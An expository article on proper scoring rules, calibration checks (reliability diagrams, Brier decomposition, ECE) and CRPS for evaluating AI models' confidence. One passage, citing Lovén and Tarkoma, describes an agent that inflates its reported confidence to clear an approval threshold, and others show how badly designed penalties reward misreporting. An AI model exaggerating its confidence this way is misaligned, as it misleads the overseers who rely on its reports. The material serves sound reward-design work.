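Training on a proper score doesn't always remove the noise. Damani and colleagues found that adding a Brier term to a correctness reward made a model's stated confidence vary less among chains of reasoning that reached the same answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, had more mixed results. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five separate times on about 7,000 questions about news events, using a different strictly proper score as the reward each time. The model trained on the log score had clearly the least noise. Training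 on the Brier score barely changed the noise, and two of the other scores seem to have increased it. The difference between the log and Brier scores held up when the team repeated those two runs, but they trained only once with each of the other three scores. An extra penalty on noise could therefore be useful.

A strong penalty can still go wrong if the model cannot remove its noise. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.9 and its reports unavoidably vary between 80% and 100%, but it could easily report 100% every time. Both ways of reporting have an expected Brier score of 0.10, so any penalty on noise makes constant certainty the better option. For a belief of 0.7 with the same amount of noise, λ would have to exceed 8 for this to happen. Designers should therefore check that confidence does not rise as noise falls.

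### Case 3: penalizing responses to evidence

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a shipment will arrive late. For half of the shipments, its search finds news of trouble at the port, and its belief that the shipment will be late is 0.9. For the other half, the search finds nothing, and its belief is 0.5. The prompt is the same each time, so a designer may see the difference between the two reported probabilities as inconsistency and penalize it.

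Let m be the average report, here 0.7, and let the penalty be λ times the squared distance from m. The expected total for a shipment is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + λ(p − m)²,

and the best report is

p = m + (q − m) / (1 + λ).

Reports shrink towards their average. At λ = 1 they move halfway, so beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 become reports of 0.8 and 0.6.

| Reports for the two groups | Expected Brier score | Variance of reports | Total at λ = 1 |
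|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (honest) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 for every shipment | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The reports are underconfident in the sense that they reflect too little of what the model found. If the penalty applies only to variance among runs about the same shipment, the pull is slightly weaker. The best reports are then about 0.81 and 0.59, if each run finds its evidence independently.

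The honest model's advantage over the constant forecast, 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, is exactly the variance of its beliefs. This is an instance of a general result. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) divides the Brier score into parts, one of which, resolution, rewards a forecaster for separating likely events from unlikely ones. It proves that resolution equals the variance of the forecaster's beliefs after correction for miscalibration. For a calibrated model, a penalty on variance across evidence therefore penalizes resolution.

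Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, use a game with two coin tosses to separate this useful variation from noise. A forecaster sees the first toss and then gives the chance that both will be heads. The honest forecast is 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. Its variance and its covariance with the outcome (a measure of how far the two move together) are both 0.0625, so all of the variation is information.

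A second forecaster sees one toss that counts and one that is irrelevant to the game, but treats both as relevant, reporting 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The covariance is still 0.0625, but the variance is 0.1875, and the remaining 0.125 is noise. This noise accounts for the whole difference between the second forecaster's expected Brier score of 0.25 and the first's of 0.125. A penalty on total variance would discourage the second forecaster from using the irrelevant toss, but it would also discourage both forecasters from using the relevant one.

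Economists have described a similar incentive in people. Scotese (1994), in *Forecast Smoothing and the Optimal Under-Utilization of Information at the Federal-Reserve*, argued that forecasters who care about their reputation will want to smooth their revisions, and tested the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts for signs of it. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, found no evidence of smoothing in the staff's revisions, though some went in the wrong direction. A human forecaster may not give in to the incentive to smooth, but reinforcement learning optimizes whatever reward the designer writes down.

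### When a variance penalty is safe

A variance penalty is safe if it is never negative and is zero whenever the model reports its belief, whatever that belief is. Honest reporting then has both the lowest expected Brier score and the lowest possible penalty, so every other report has a higher expected total. A penalty on stated uncertainty fails this test because it is positive for every honest report except 0 and 1. A penalty on noise passes, but a penalty on variation across evidence fails whenever the evidence changes what an honest model should believe.

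Designers should hold the evidence fixed, run the model again and penalize only the differences that remain between its reports. Saving the retrieved pages is not enough for a model that reasons at length. The model may detect a contradiction in a document in one run and miss it in another, and it should then report different probabilities from the same pages. The strictest version of the rule also fixes the reasoning and repeats only the final step, in which the model writes its probability. Evaluators can still measure how much the reasoning varies, but they should let only the Brier score penalize that variation.

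Calculating noise as variance minus covariance, as in the coin game, is useful for diagnosis but unsafe as a penalty, because the result can be negative. For the shrunken shipment reports of 0.8 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01 and the covariance with the outcome is 0.02, so the calculated noise is −0.01 and the penalty would become a bonus for underconfidence.

### How the distortions appear in calibration data

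To check calibration, an evaluator groups the reports by stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. The table shows the results for ideal reporters under each of the two unsafe penalties, and for an honest model with noise. The noisy model has beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 equally often, and each report is randomly 0.1 too high or too low.

| Source of distortion | Stated probability | How often the event happens |
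|---|---|---|
| Penalty on stated uncertainty, λ = 0.5 | 70% | 60% |
| | 90% | 70% |
| | 100% | between 75% and 100% |
| Noise, without any penalty | 50% | 60% |
| | 70% | 70% |
| | 90% | 80% |
| Penalty on variation across evidence, λ = 1 | 60% | 50% |
| | 80% | 90% |

A penalty on stated uncertainty makes reports vary more than the actual outcome rates and produces many reports of 0% or 100%. A penalty on how much reports change with the evidence makes them vary less than the outcome rates. This second effect is clearest within a group of similar questions, because mixing questions with different averages can obscure it.

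Noise can closely resemble overconfidence. In both cases, when the stated probability rises by 20 points, the event's actual frequency rises by only 10. Repeating the runs with the same evidence and averaging the reports separates the two causes. The noisy model's averages return to the correct 80% and 60%, while the overconfident model gives the same inflated numbers every time.

An evaluator can also check how far a model's forecast moves as it updates. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the coin game, the forecast starts at 0.25, so uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and falls to zero once the outcome is known. An honest forecaster's expected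 movement is therefore also 0.1875. If a penalty with λ = 1 pulls the forecasts after the first toss toward 0.25, to 0.125 and 0.375, expected movement drops to 0.156, and an evaluator can detect the underreaction from the shortfall.

Too much movement is also common. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts in a large geopolitical tournament moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that some excess may be random error in the reports. The paper applied the test to AI agents and showed that noise adds to measured movement, so a rational agent can appear to overreact. Noise can also hide underreaction. In the coin game, a random error with a standard deviation of 0.125 in the middle report would exactly cancel the shortfall. The evaluator should therefore estimate the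 noise from repeated runs before interpreting the movement.

### The case for predictable outputs

The best argument for variance penalties is that people and automated systems have to act on what a model says. A forecast that keeps changing can lead to damaging reversals, and users may stop listening to it. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024) say in *Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* that the centre's official forecasts must stay consistent from one to the next to maintain public confidence. Turtel and colleagues similarly suggest that a less noisy AI forecaster may be preferable when someone acts directly on individual forecasts.

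Hurricane forecasters have long followed this advice. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011) explains that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the new one, and that forecasters normally make changes in small steps. Its example is Hurricane Dennis. When the computer models swung west towards New Orleans, forecasters moved the official forecast only as far as Alabama. Half a day later the models swung back east, which left the official forecast very close to the track the storm took.

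One example chosen for a training talk proves little, but there is a good reason why caution might have helped. *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from three weather centres over three hurricane seasons. The storms for which one centre's forecasts jumped most were usually not the ones for which the other centres' forecasts jumped most. This suggests that the jumps came mainly from flaws in individual models or from running too few simulations, not from the weather. A forecaster who discounts such jumps is removing noise, and her belief has changed less than the model's output. She is hedging if she believes the storm's likely path has moved but still publishes something closer to the old forecast.

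A forecast's steadiness is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Richardson and colleagues found no useful link between jumpiness and skill, and advised users to judge uncertainty from the spread of simulated tracks instead. For the European centre's forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, that spread correlated with the error at 0.45 to 0.67, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 for the size of the latest jump.

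Where a system can report a probability, a fixed decision rule makes decisions predictable without distorting the forecast. Suppose the owner of the shipments orders a replacement whenever the chance of delay is at least 60%. That is the right threshold if a needless replacement costs $60 and an uncovered delay costs $40. With honest reports of 0.9 and 0.5, the owner replaces only the first group. The smoothed reports of 0.8 and 0.6 are more consistent, but they lead the owner to replace both groups, which raises the expected cost of each shipment in the second group from $20 to $30.

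A fixed rule can still reverse the decision repeatedly when the probability hovers near the threshold. If reversals are expensive, the owner can order a replacement at 65% and cancel only if the probability falls below 55%. The cost of changing course should affect the decision, and this rule lets it do so without distorting the reported probability. This is harder with a single published hurricane track, because the track is both the forecast and the basis for evacuation plans.

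*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that follows this division of labour. The system gives probabilities for routine decisions, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a court document, and the organization controls the thresholds. The design guarantees that the probabilities don't depend on the order of the options, where variation would be a fault, but they can still change with the evidence. On held-out documents, a first version trained on real legal documents agreed with the language model already in use 91% of the time, though the team left the full evaluation on real data to a companion paper.

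The decision rule keeps reports honest only if the model gains nothing from the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that when an agent values approval, an approval rule gives it another payoff that depends on its report. Suppose an agent may act only if it reports at least 90% confidence, and its belief is 0.8. Reporting 0.9 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01, so it will exaggerate if it values permission more than that. Designers can avoid this by training the reported probability on its score alone, with no reward for being allowed to act.

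## Checking calibration before comparing sharpness

A Brier score of 0.20 can come from a calibrated forecaster who knows little or from a better-informed one who exaggerates. The first needs more information, while the second only needs to state less extreme probabilities. Meteorologists tell them apart by checking calibration before comparing sharpness.

### The reliability diagram

The check begins with every forecast a forecaster has made, including the ones nobody remembers. The evaluator then takes four steps:

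1. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that all the 70% forecasts are together.
2. Count how often the event happened in each group.
3. Plot that frequency against the stated probability.
4. Compare sharpness among the forecasters whose points lie close to the diagonal.

Meteorologists call the plot a reliability diagram. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecaster predicted. An overconfident forecaster's points form a line flatter than the diagonal, because the high probabilities are too high and the low ones too low. When an AI model states its confidence in an answer, the event is that the answer is correct. The diagram usually includes a count of the forecasts in each group, which shows how sharp the forecasts are and how much data is behind each point.

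In *Radar Maxima*, Hess (2025) applied these checks at the German weather service. The service runs 20 simulations of the coming hours, and the share of them with heavy rain gives a raw probability. Radar Maxima is a statistical correction, trained on past forecasts and radar measurements, that gives the chance of heavy rain within 40 km. Hess tested both at 399 weather stations on forecasts for 2024, defining heavy rain as more than 5 mm in an hour.

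For both products, the average forecast probability almost matched the overall frequency of heavy rain, but the reliability diagrams showed that heavy rain happened less often than forecast when either product gave it a chance above 5%. The average didn't reveal this overforecasting because a large number of very small probabilities were slightly too low, which offset it. The correction reduced the overforecasting but didn't eliminate it.

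Hess measured sharpness as the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. As lead time increased, this ratio fell from 80% to 60% for Radar Maxima, and from just under 60% to between 30% and 40% for the raw forecasts. The comparison is rough because neither product was fully calibrated and rain somewhere in an area is a different event from rain at a single point.

### Calibration and honesty

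A calibrated forecaster is not necessarily honest. For example, a model might estimate that half of the shipments each have a 90% chance of being late and the other half a 50% chance, but report 70% for every shipment. If 70% of the shipments are late, its reports are perfectly calibrated, even though they leave out the difference it found between the two groups.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's own judgment, it can match what happens, and it can benefit the people who act on it. The constant 70% forecast is calibrated, but it does not match the model's judgment or help the owner decide which shipments to replace.

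Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out that, of the three, only the match between the forecast and the forecaster's judgment is entirely under the forecaster's control, but that other people can rarely verify it. This is one reason to use proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, even if nobody can check that they did.

Murphy's requirement also rules out hiding all doubt. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy calls the common practice of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", meaning inconsistency with the forecaster's own judgment.

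### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster makes N forecasts using a limited set of probabilities. She states the probability pₖ on nₖ occasions, and the event happens on a share oₖ of them. Let ō be the event's overall frequency, or base rate. Then

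reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

The name "reliability" is confusing because a higher value is worse. The term measures the squared distance between the points on the reliability diagram and the diagonal, so "calibration error" is a clearer name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from those when it is unlikely. Uncertainty depends only on the event.

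Consider a town where it rains on half of all days. Half of the days have an 80% chance of rain, and the other half have a 20% chance. The table compares four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Report on the wetter days | Report on the drier days | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
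| Overconfident | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

All but the constant forecaster have the same resolution, because they sort the days into the same two groups. They differ only in the probabilities they assign to those groups. Even the reversed forecaster, who has by far the worst score, provides useful information to anyone who notices the reversal.

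Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms using recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. Calibration error is how much recalibration improves the Brier score. For the overconfident forecaster, recalibration turns 1 and 0 into 0.8 and 0.2, and the score falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on a constant forecast of the base rate, here 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Recalibration can therefore remove calibration error but cannot increase resolution.

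The table also shows why a calibration check should not be used as a pass-or-fail test for choosing a forecaster. Such a test would select the constant forecaster and reject the overconfident one, who has the better Brier score. The choice also depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster receives an infinite penalty because it rains on some of the days she said were certain to be dry.

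### The sharpness principle

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery conjectured in 2007 that making ideal forecasts is equivalent to maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. They deliberately stated this sharpness principle loosely because they did not know how strict the calibration had to be. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) identifies the right condition, which it calls auto-calibration, and proves the principle under it.

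A forecaster is autocalibrated if, across the occasions when she issues a given forecast, outcomes follow that forecast. For rain, this means it rains on 80% of the days when she says 80%, and likewise for every other probability she uses. For temperature, it means temperatures follow a given distribution on the days when she issues it.

For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the proof is short. When an autocalibrated forecaster states p, the event happens with probability p, so her expected score on those occasions is

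p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Her overall expected score is the average of p(1 − p). It depends only on her forecasts, and it falls as they move towards 0 or 1. The sharper of two autocalibrated forecasters therefore has the better expected score. In the table, the average is 0.25 for the constant forecaster and 0.16 for the calibrated one, the same as their Brier scores. For the overconfident forecaster, the average is 0 but the Brier score is 0.20, because she is not autocalibrated.

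Tsyplakov's proof covers every proper scoring rule, but each rule has its own measure of sharpness, and these measures can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose the calibrated forecaster has a rival who knows for certain what will happen on 30% of days and says 50% on the rest. Both are autocalibrated, but the calibrated forecaster has the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.175), while the rival has the better log score (0.485 against 0.500).

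Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, shows that such disagreements cannot arise when one forecaster's forecasts contain all the information in another's, because the first forecaster's resolution is then at least as high under every proper scoring rule. An autocalibrated forecaster who uses more of the same evidence will therefore never have a worse expected score than one who uses less.

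Tsyplakov acknowledged a practical weakness in the principle. It compares only perfectly autocalibrated forecasters, and real forecasters seldom are. Pohle adds that forecasters may have to choose between using more information and staying calibrated. In Pohle's example, the outcome is the sum of two independent random quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster can observe one of them, but only with noise.

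| Strategy | Average squared error, noise variance 0.5 | Average squared error, noise variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the measurement and always forecast 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Report the measurement as it stands | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shrink the measurement towards 0 to allow for noise | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Reporting the noisy measurement unchanged is miscalibrated, but when the noise is small, it is still better than ignoring the measurement. The sharpness principle cannot be used to compare these two strategies. Pohle therefore proposes a broader principle of minimizing calibration error and maximizing resolution together. This is equivalent to getting the best expected score, and it applies to both calibrated and miscalibrated forecasters.

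### Where weaker checks fail

Many common calibration checks are weaker than autocalibration, and the sharpest forecaster who passes them may be a bad one. The weakest check compares the average forecast with the event's overall frequency. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster could toss a coin each morning and announce either a 0% or a 100% chance of rain. Her average forecast would match the 50% frequency of rain, and no forecaster could be sharper, but she would be wrong half the time. An evaluator who compares only an AI model's average confidence with its overall accuracy is using the same check.

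For numerical forecasts, evaluators often check coverage, meaning whether 90% of outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 90% intervals. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of four forecasters. All four forecasters' 90% intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes, although two forecasters made systematic errors on individual occasions. The average interval width ranged from 3.29 for the ideal forecaster to 4.65 for one who ignored current conditions. In this case, checking coverage and then choosing the narrowest intervals would have identified the ideal forecaster.

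That method does not always work. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, tried to prove that a forecaster who passes this kind of check at every level can't be sharper on average than the ideal one, with sharpness measured by variance. The proof was wrong, and the following year Pal gave a counterexample, which Machete (2012) reproduces in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*. In it, two situations occur equally often. Outcomes tend to be higher than the forecaster expects in one and lower in the other. The errors cancel when the evaluator pools all the forecasts, so coverage is perfect, but the forecasts can have an average variance of 0.625, lower than the ideal forecasts' 0.656.

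Grouping the forecasts by stated probability would expose both failures. It would show that rain falls on only half of the days when the coin-tosser forecasts a 100% chance, and that the probabilities from Pal's forecaster are too low in one situation and too high in the other.

### Why a weighted sum does not work

A designer might try to turn the principle into a single number by adding the calibration error to a penalty for lack of sharpness:

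calibration error + w × average of p(1 − p).

With w = 1, the calibrated forecaster in the rain example gets 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and the overconfident one gets 0.04 + 0 = 0.04. Lower is better, so the sum ranks the overconfident forecaster first, whereas the Brier score ranks the calibrated one first.

The Brier score is also a sum of calibration error and a sharpness term, but Tsyplakov explains that in a proper score this term measures the sharpness of the *recalibrated* forecast. For the rain example, it is the average of oₖ(1 − oₖ), which is 0.16 for both forecasters. Exaggerating doesn't change this value because it doesn't change how often it rains. The weighted sum fails because it uses the sharpness of the *stated* forecast, which a forecaster can improve at will.

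The weighted sum contains the penalty on stated uncertainty from the previous section, so it also pushes reports away from 50%. A smaller weight reduces this distortion but doesn't eliminate it. At w = 0.25, a forecaster whose honest reports are 0.8 and 0.2 scores best by reporting 0.9 and 0.1.

A weighted sum of calibration error and *resolution* would not have this problem. An honest forecaster who makes full use of her information has no calibration error and the highest resolution that the information allows, so no other report would score better, whatever positive weights are chosen. But both terms describe groups of forecasts, and a reward designer often has to grade one answer at a time. The ordinary Brier score can grade single answers and needs no weights.

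### Expected calibration error

AI researchers often summarize a reliability diagram with one number, the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |accuracy in bin k − average confidence in bin k|.

ECE uses the absolute distance from the diagonal, while Murphy's term uses the squared distance. In the rain example, ECE is 0.2 for the overconfident forecaster and 0 for both the constant and the calibrated forecasters, so it gives no credit for sharpness. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative.

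Measures of discrimination have the opposite fault. In a review of a book on forecast verification, Glahn (2004) criticized its strong emphasis on the ROC, a curve that shows how well forecasts separate events from non-events, because the ROC does not consider calibration. The calibrated and overconfident forecasters have identical ROC curves, since they rank the days in the same order. The Brier score separates these two forecasters, and it also separates both from the constant forecaster, which ECE cannot distinguish from the calibrated one.

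ECE also depends on how answers are binned. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to half of its answers and gets 90% of them right, then assigns 90% confidence to the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.3 if each confidence level has its own bin, but 0 if a single bin covers everything above 50%, because the average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 75%.

Very narrow bins cause a different problem. If each bin contains one answer, ECE becomes the average distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). This is the improper score from the first section, which rewards a model for claiming certainty in any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

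Binning also affects Murphy's decomposition. Siegert explains that when forecasts within a bin differ, the three terms describe a set of forecasts in which the bin's average replaces each forecast. For the model that states 60% and 90%, the terms from a single bin add up to 0.1875, but its actual Brier score is 0.255. Siegert instead calculates the terms as differences between scores, so that they always add up to the actual Brier score. The evaluator can also recalibrate with a smooth curve, such as logistic regression, instead of bins.

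### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely produces a perfect reliability diagram. If it states 80% confidence on 20 questions, the number of correct answers will differ from 16 by about 1.4 on average by chance, which gives an average ECE of 0.07 for that group. With 500 questions, the average falls to 0.014. So two models with ECEs of 0.05 and 0.08 on a small test may be equally well calibrated.

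Chance also distorts the decomposition. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that estimates from sample data overstate how good a score recalibration could achieve. The observed frequencies partly reflect chance, so a correction fitted to them will not work as well on new questions. The evaluator can avoid this by fitting the correction on one set of questions and testing it on another.

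An evaluator can run a simulation to find out how much of an ECE could be due to luck. She keeps the model's stated probabilities, draws random outcomes as if every probability were correct, and calculates the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs to expect from a perfectly calibrated model. Hess uses a related method, resampling the real data to put an error bar on each point in the reliability diagram.

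Repeated runs do not solve the problem. Fifty answers to each of 20 questions make 1,000 answers, but if the model has learned something wrong about one question, all 50 answers to it may repeat the mistake. The evaluator should therefore resample whole questions rather than single answers.

Checking calibration for rare events requires especially large samples. At a typical German station, rain above 25 mm in an hour happens less than once every four years. Hess had a year of forecasts for 399 stations, but still warned that the evidence was limited at the 5 mm threshold and weaker at higher ones.

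### The forecaster's dilemma

People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that selecting cases this way rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

Suppose a severe storm strikes on one day in 20. An honest forecaster with no further information gives a 5% chance every day, and an alarmist gives 100%.

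| Days the evaluator grades | Brier score, honest forecaster | Brier score, alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Storm days only | 0.90 | 0 |
| All days | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The Brier score is proper, but that protects honesty only if the evaluator does not use the outcomes to decide which forecasts to grade.

Sorting forecasts by outcome misleads even when nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, leading someone to ask whether the forecast had predicted the rush. If you look only at days like this, even a calibrated forecast will seem too low. Similarly, the calibrated rain forecaster gives an average forecast of 68% on days when it rained and 32% on dry days, so she seems too cautious in both groups. A reliability diagram avoids this illusion because it groups days by forecast.

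Hess saw a similar bias among working forecasters who tested Radar Maxima in 2023 and 2024. Some complained that calibration lowered the probabilities too much and asked for stronger signals. They were sensitive to missed storms and often tolerated considerable overforecasting. Yet an uncalibrated product had sometimes given a 100% chance of rain when none fell.

An evaluator who examines only an AI model's harmful mistakes will favor the model that expressed doubt about everything, including the answers it got right. Incident reviews are useful for finding causes, but they cannot show whether the model's confidence was justified. Judging that requires all the answers, or a sample chosen without regard to the outcomes. An evaluator who cares mainly about disasters can define the event in advance, such as "more than 25 mm of rain in an hour", and score the probability forecast for it every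 day.

### How well calibrated human forecasters are

US weather forecasters are the best-known example of well-calibrated experts. Murphy and Winkler studied them in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), about a decade after they began issuing rain probabilities nationwide, and found that these probabilities closely matched how often it rained.

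This record shows that people can learn to state accurate probabilities, but it doesn't show how much regular scoring helped. The forecasters also made the same kind of forecast every day, learned the outcome quickly and had other forecasts to consult, while many experts have none of these advantages.

The results for economic forecasts are more mixed. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the average forecasts of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, and the decomposition showed that this was due to a loss of resolution. The forecasters had less information about the next quarter, but they did not make systematic mistakes.

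The Bank of England's forecasts, which give a range of possible values, did less well. Their resolution gradually fell towards zero at longer forecast horizons, and from that point their calibration error often rose. Recalibration could in principle correct that error but not restore the lost information.

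## Scoring a set of sampled answers

Some systems produce many possible outcomes without stating a probability. For example, a weather service may run 50 simulations of the coming week from slightly different starting conditions and publish them all. Meteorologists call this set an ensemble, each simulation a member, and the variation among members the spread. If 35 of the 50 members show rain in Boston, the ensemble implies a 70% chance of rain, which the Brier score can grade. But temperatures, arrival dates and written answers can take many values, so evaluators need a score that works on the samples directly.

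### Why squared error favours a single answer

An obvious method is to compute the squared error of each sample and average the results. If the system draws its samples without knowing the outcome,

expected squared error = (difference of means)² + variance of samples + variance of outcomes.

The first term compares the average sample with the average outcome. The middle term penalizes spread among the samples and is zero only when they are all identical. The last term is the same for every forecaster. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. A system that samples from exactly this distribution has an expected error of 9 + 9 = 18, while one that answers "20°C" every time has an expected error of 9.

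Grading the average of the samples removes most of this penalty, because with M samples the middle term shrinks to 1/M of its size. But the score gives the system almost no incentive to have the right spread. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that squared error distinguishes forecasts only by their means, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

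The mean may also be a value that never occurs. Suppose a shipment takes 2 days if the port stays open and 10 days if it closes, with equal probability. The shipment will never take 6 days, but answering "6 days" every time has an expected squared error of 16, against 32 for honest sampling. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) illustrate the same problem in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, using data that fall into two clusters. They point out that popular benchmarks for models that predict values in tables rely mainly on squared error, even when the models produce full distributions.

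### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, solves this problem by adding a second term:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent samples from the forecast, and E stands for the average. The first term is the average distance between a sample and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two samples. Lower scores are better, so the second term offsets the penalty for spread.

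In the shipment example, "6 days" is always 4 days from the outcome, and an honest sample is also 4 days away on average. But two honest samples differ by 8 days half the time, so their average distance is 4 days and the second term is 2. Honest sampling therefore scores 4 − 2 = 2, while the fixed answer scores 4.

In the next table, the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The samples also follow a bell curve centred on 0, but their spread varies.

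| Standard deviation of the samples | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between samples | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer 0) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.66 |

Without the second term, the fixed answer beats honest sampling by 0.80 to 1.13. With it, honest sampling beats the fixed answer by 0.56 to 0.80 and also beats samples that vary too much.

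The factor of ½ in the reward for varied answers is essential. In the bell-curve example, multiplying the average distance between samples by 0.25 instead makes the best standard deviation 0.38, which is overconfident. Multiplying it by 0.6 makes the best standard deviation 1.60, which is underconfident. With a multiple above about 0.71, the score keeps improving as the samples move further apart.

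The yes-or-no case shows why ½ is the right factor. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and let p be the share of samples that say yes. The first term is then the distance between p and y, and the second is p(1 − p). Their difference is

|p − y| − p(1 − p) = (p − y)²,

which is the Brier score. The distance alone is the improper score that rewards false certainty, and subtracting p(1 − p) makes it strictly proper.

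The same reasoning applies to numerical outcomes. Pic and colleagues explain that the CRPS is the sum, over every possible threshold, of the Brier scores for predicting whether the outcome falls at or below that threshold. Honest sampling gives the best expected Brier score at each threshold, so it also gives the best expected CRPS.

The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore use it to compare an ensemble with a single forecast. According to *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a version that measures improvement over a reference forecast is now a standard measure of ensemble skill.

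Squaring the distances in the formula would undo the correction, because the second term would then exactly cancel the variance of the samples and leave only the squared error of their mean.

### Correcting for small ensembles

Averaging the distances over all M² pairs of members is the simplest way to calculate the second term, but it makes the term too small. M of those pairs match a member with itself, at a distance of zero, so the result is only (M − 1)/M of what it should be, or half with two members.

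The table shows the effect in the bell-curve example. Always answering 0 still scores 0.80.

| Members | Expected score for honest sampling | Standard deviation with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

When an ensemble has two members, honest sampling scores worse than the fixed answer. Training a model on this score with small ensembles would teach it to be overconfident.

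The "fair" version of the CRPS averages only over pairs of different members, so it divides by M(M − 1) instead of M². With this change, the expected score for honest sampling is 0.56 for any ensemble of two or more members. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) describes fair scores as rewarding ensembles whose members behave as if they and the outcome came from the same distribution.

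*Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation for the scoringrules package, explains that the package uses the uncorrected score by default because decision-makers usually have only the ensemble members to work with. Similarly, an evaluator should use the uncorrected score if an AI model gives a user three possible answers, and the fair score if the evaluator draws three samples to learn about the model's underlying distribution.

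The fair version requires independent samples. With two samples, it gives a perfect score of zero whenever the outcome lies between them. To get that score, a system that could coordinate its samples would put one far too low and the other far too high. A reward designer should therefore generate each sample in a separate run, with no access to the others.

In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) identify a related flaw. If every member but one matches the outcome exactly, the last one can take any value without changing the fair score. This is more likely when a computer rounds numbers heavily to save time, as is common in training. They propose an "almost fair" score that weights the fair version at 95% and the uncorrected one at 5%. In the bell-curve example with two members, the best standard deviation under this score is about 0.95, which is only slightly overconfident.

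### Checking spread against error

The CRPS combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a poor score does not show whether an ensemble has too much spread or too little. Meteorologists use two further checks for that.

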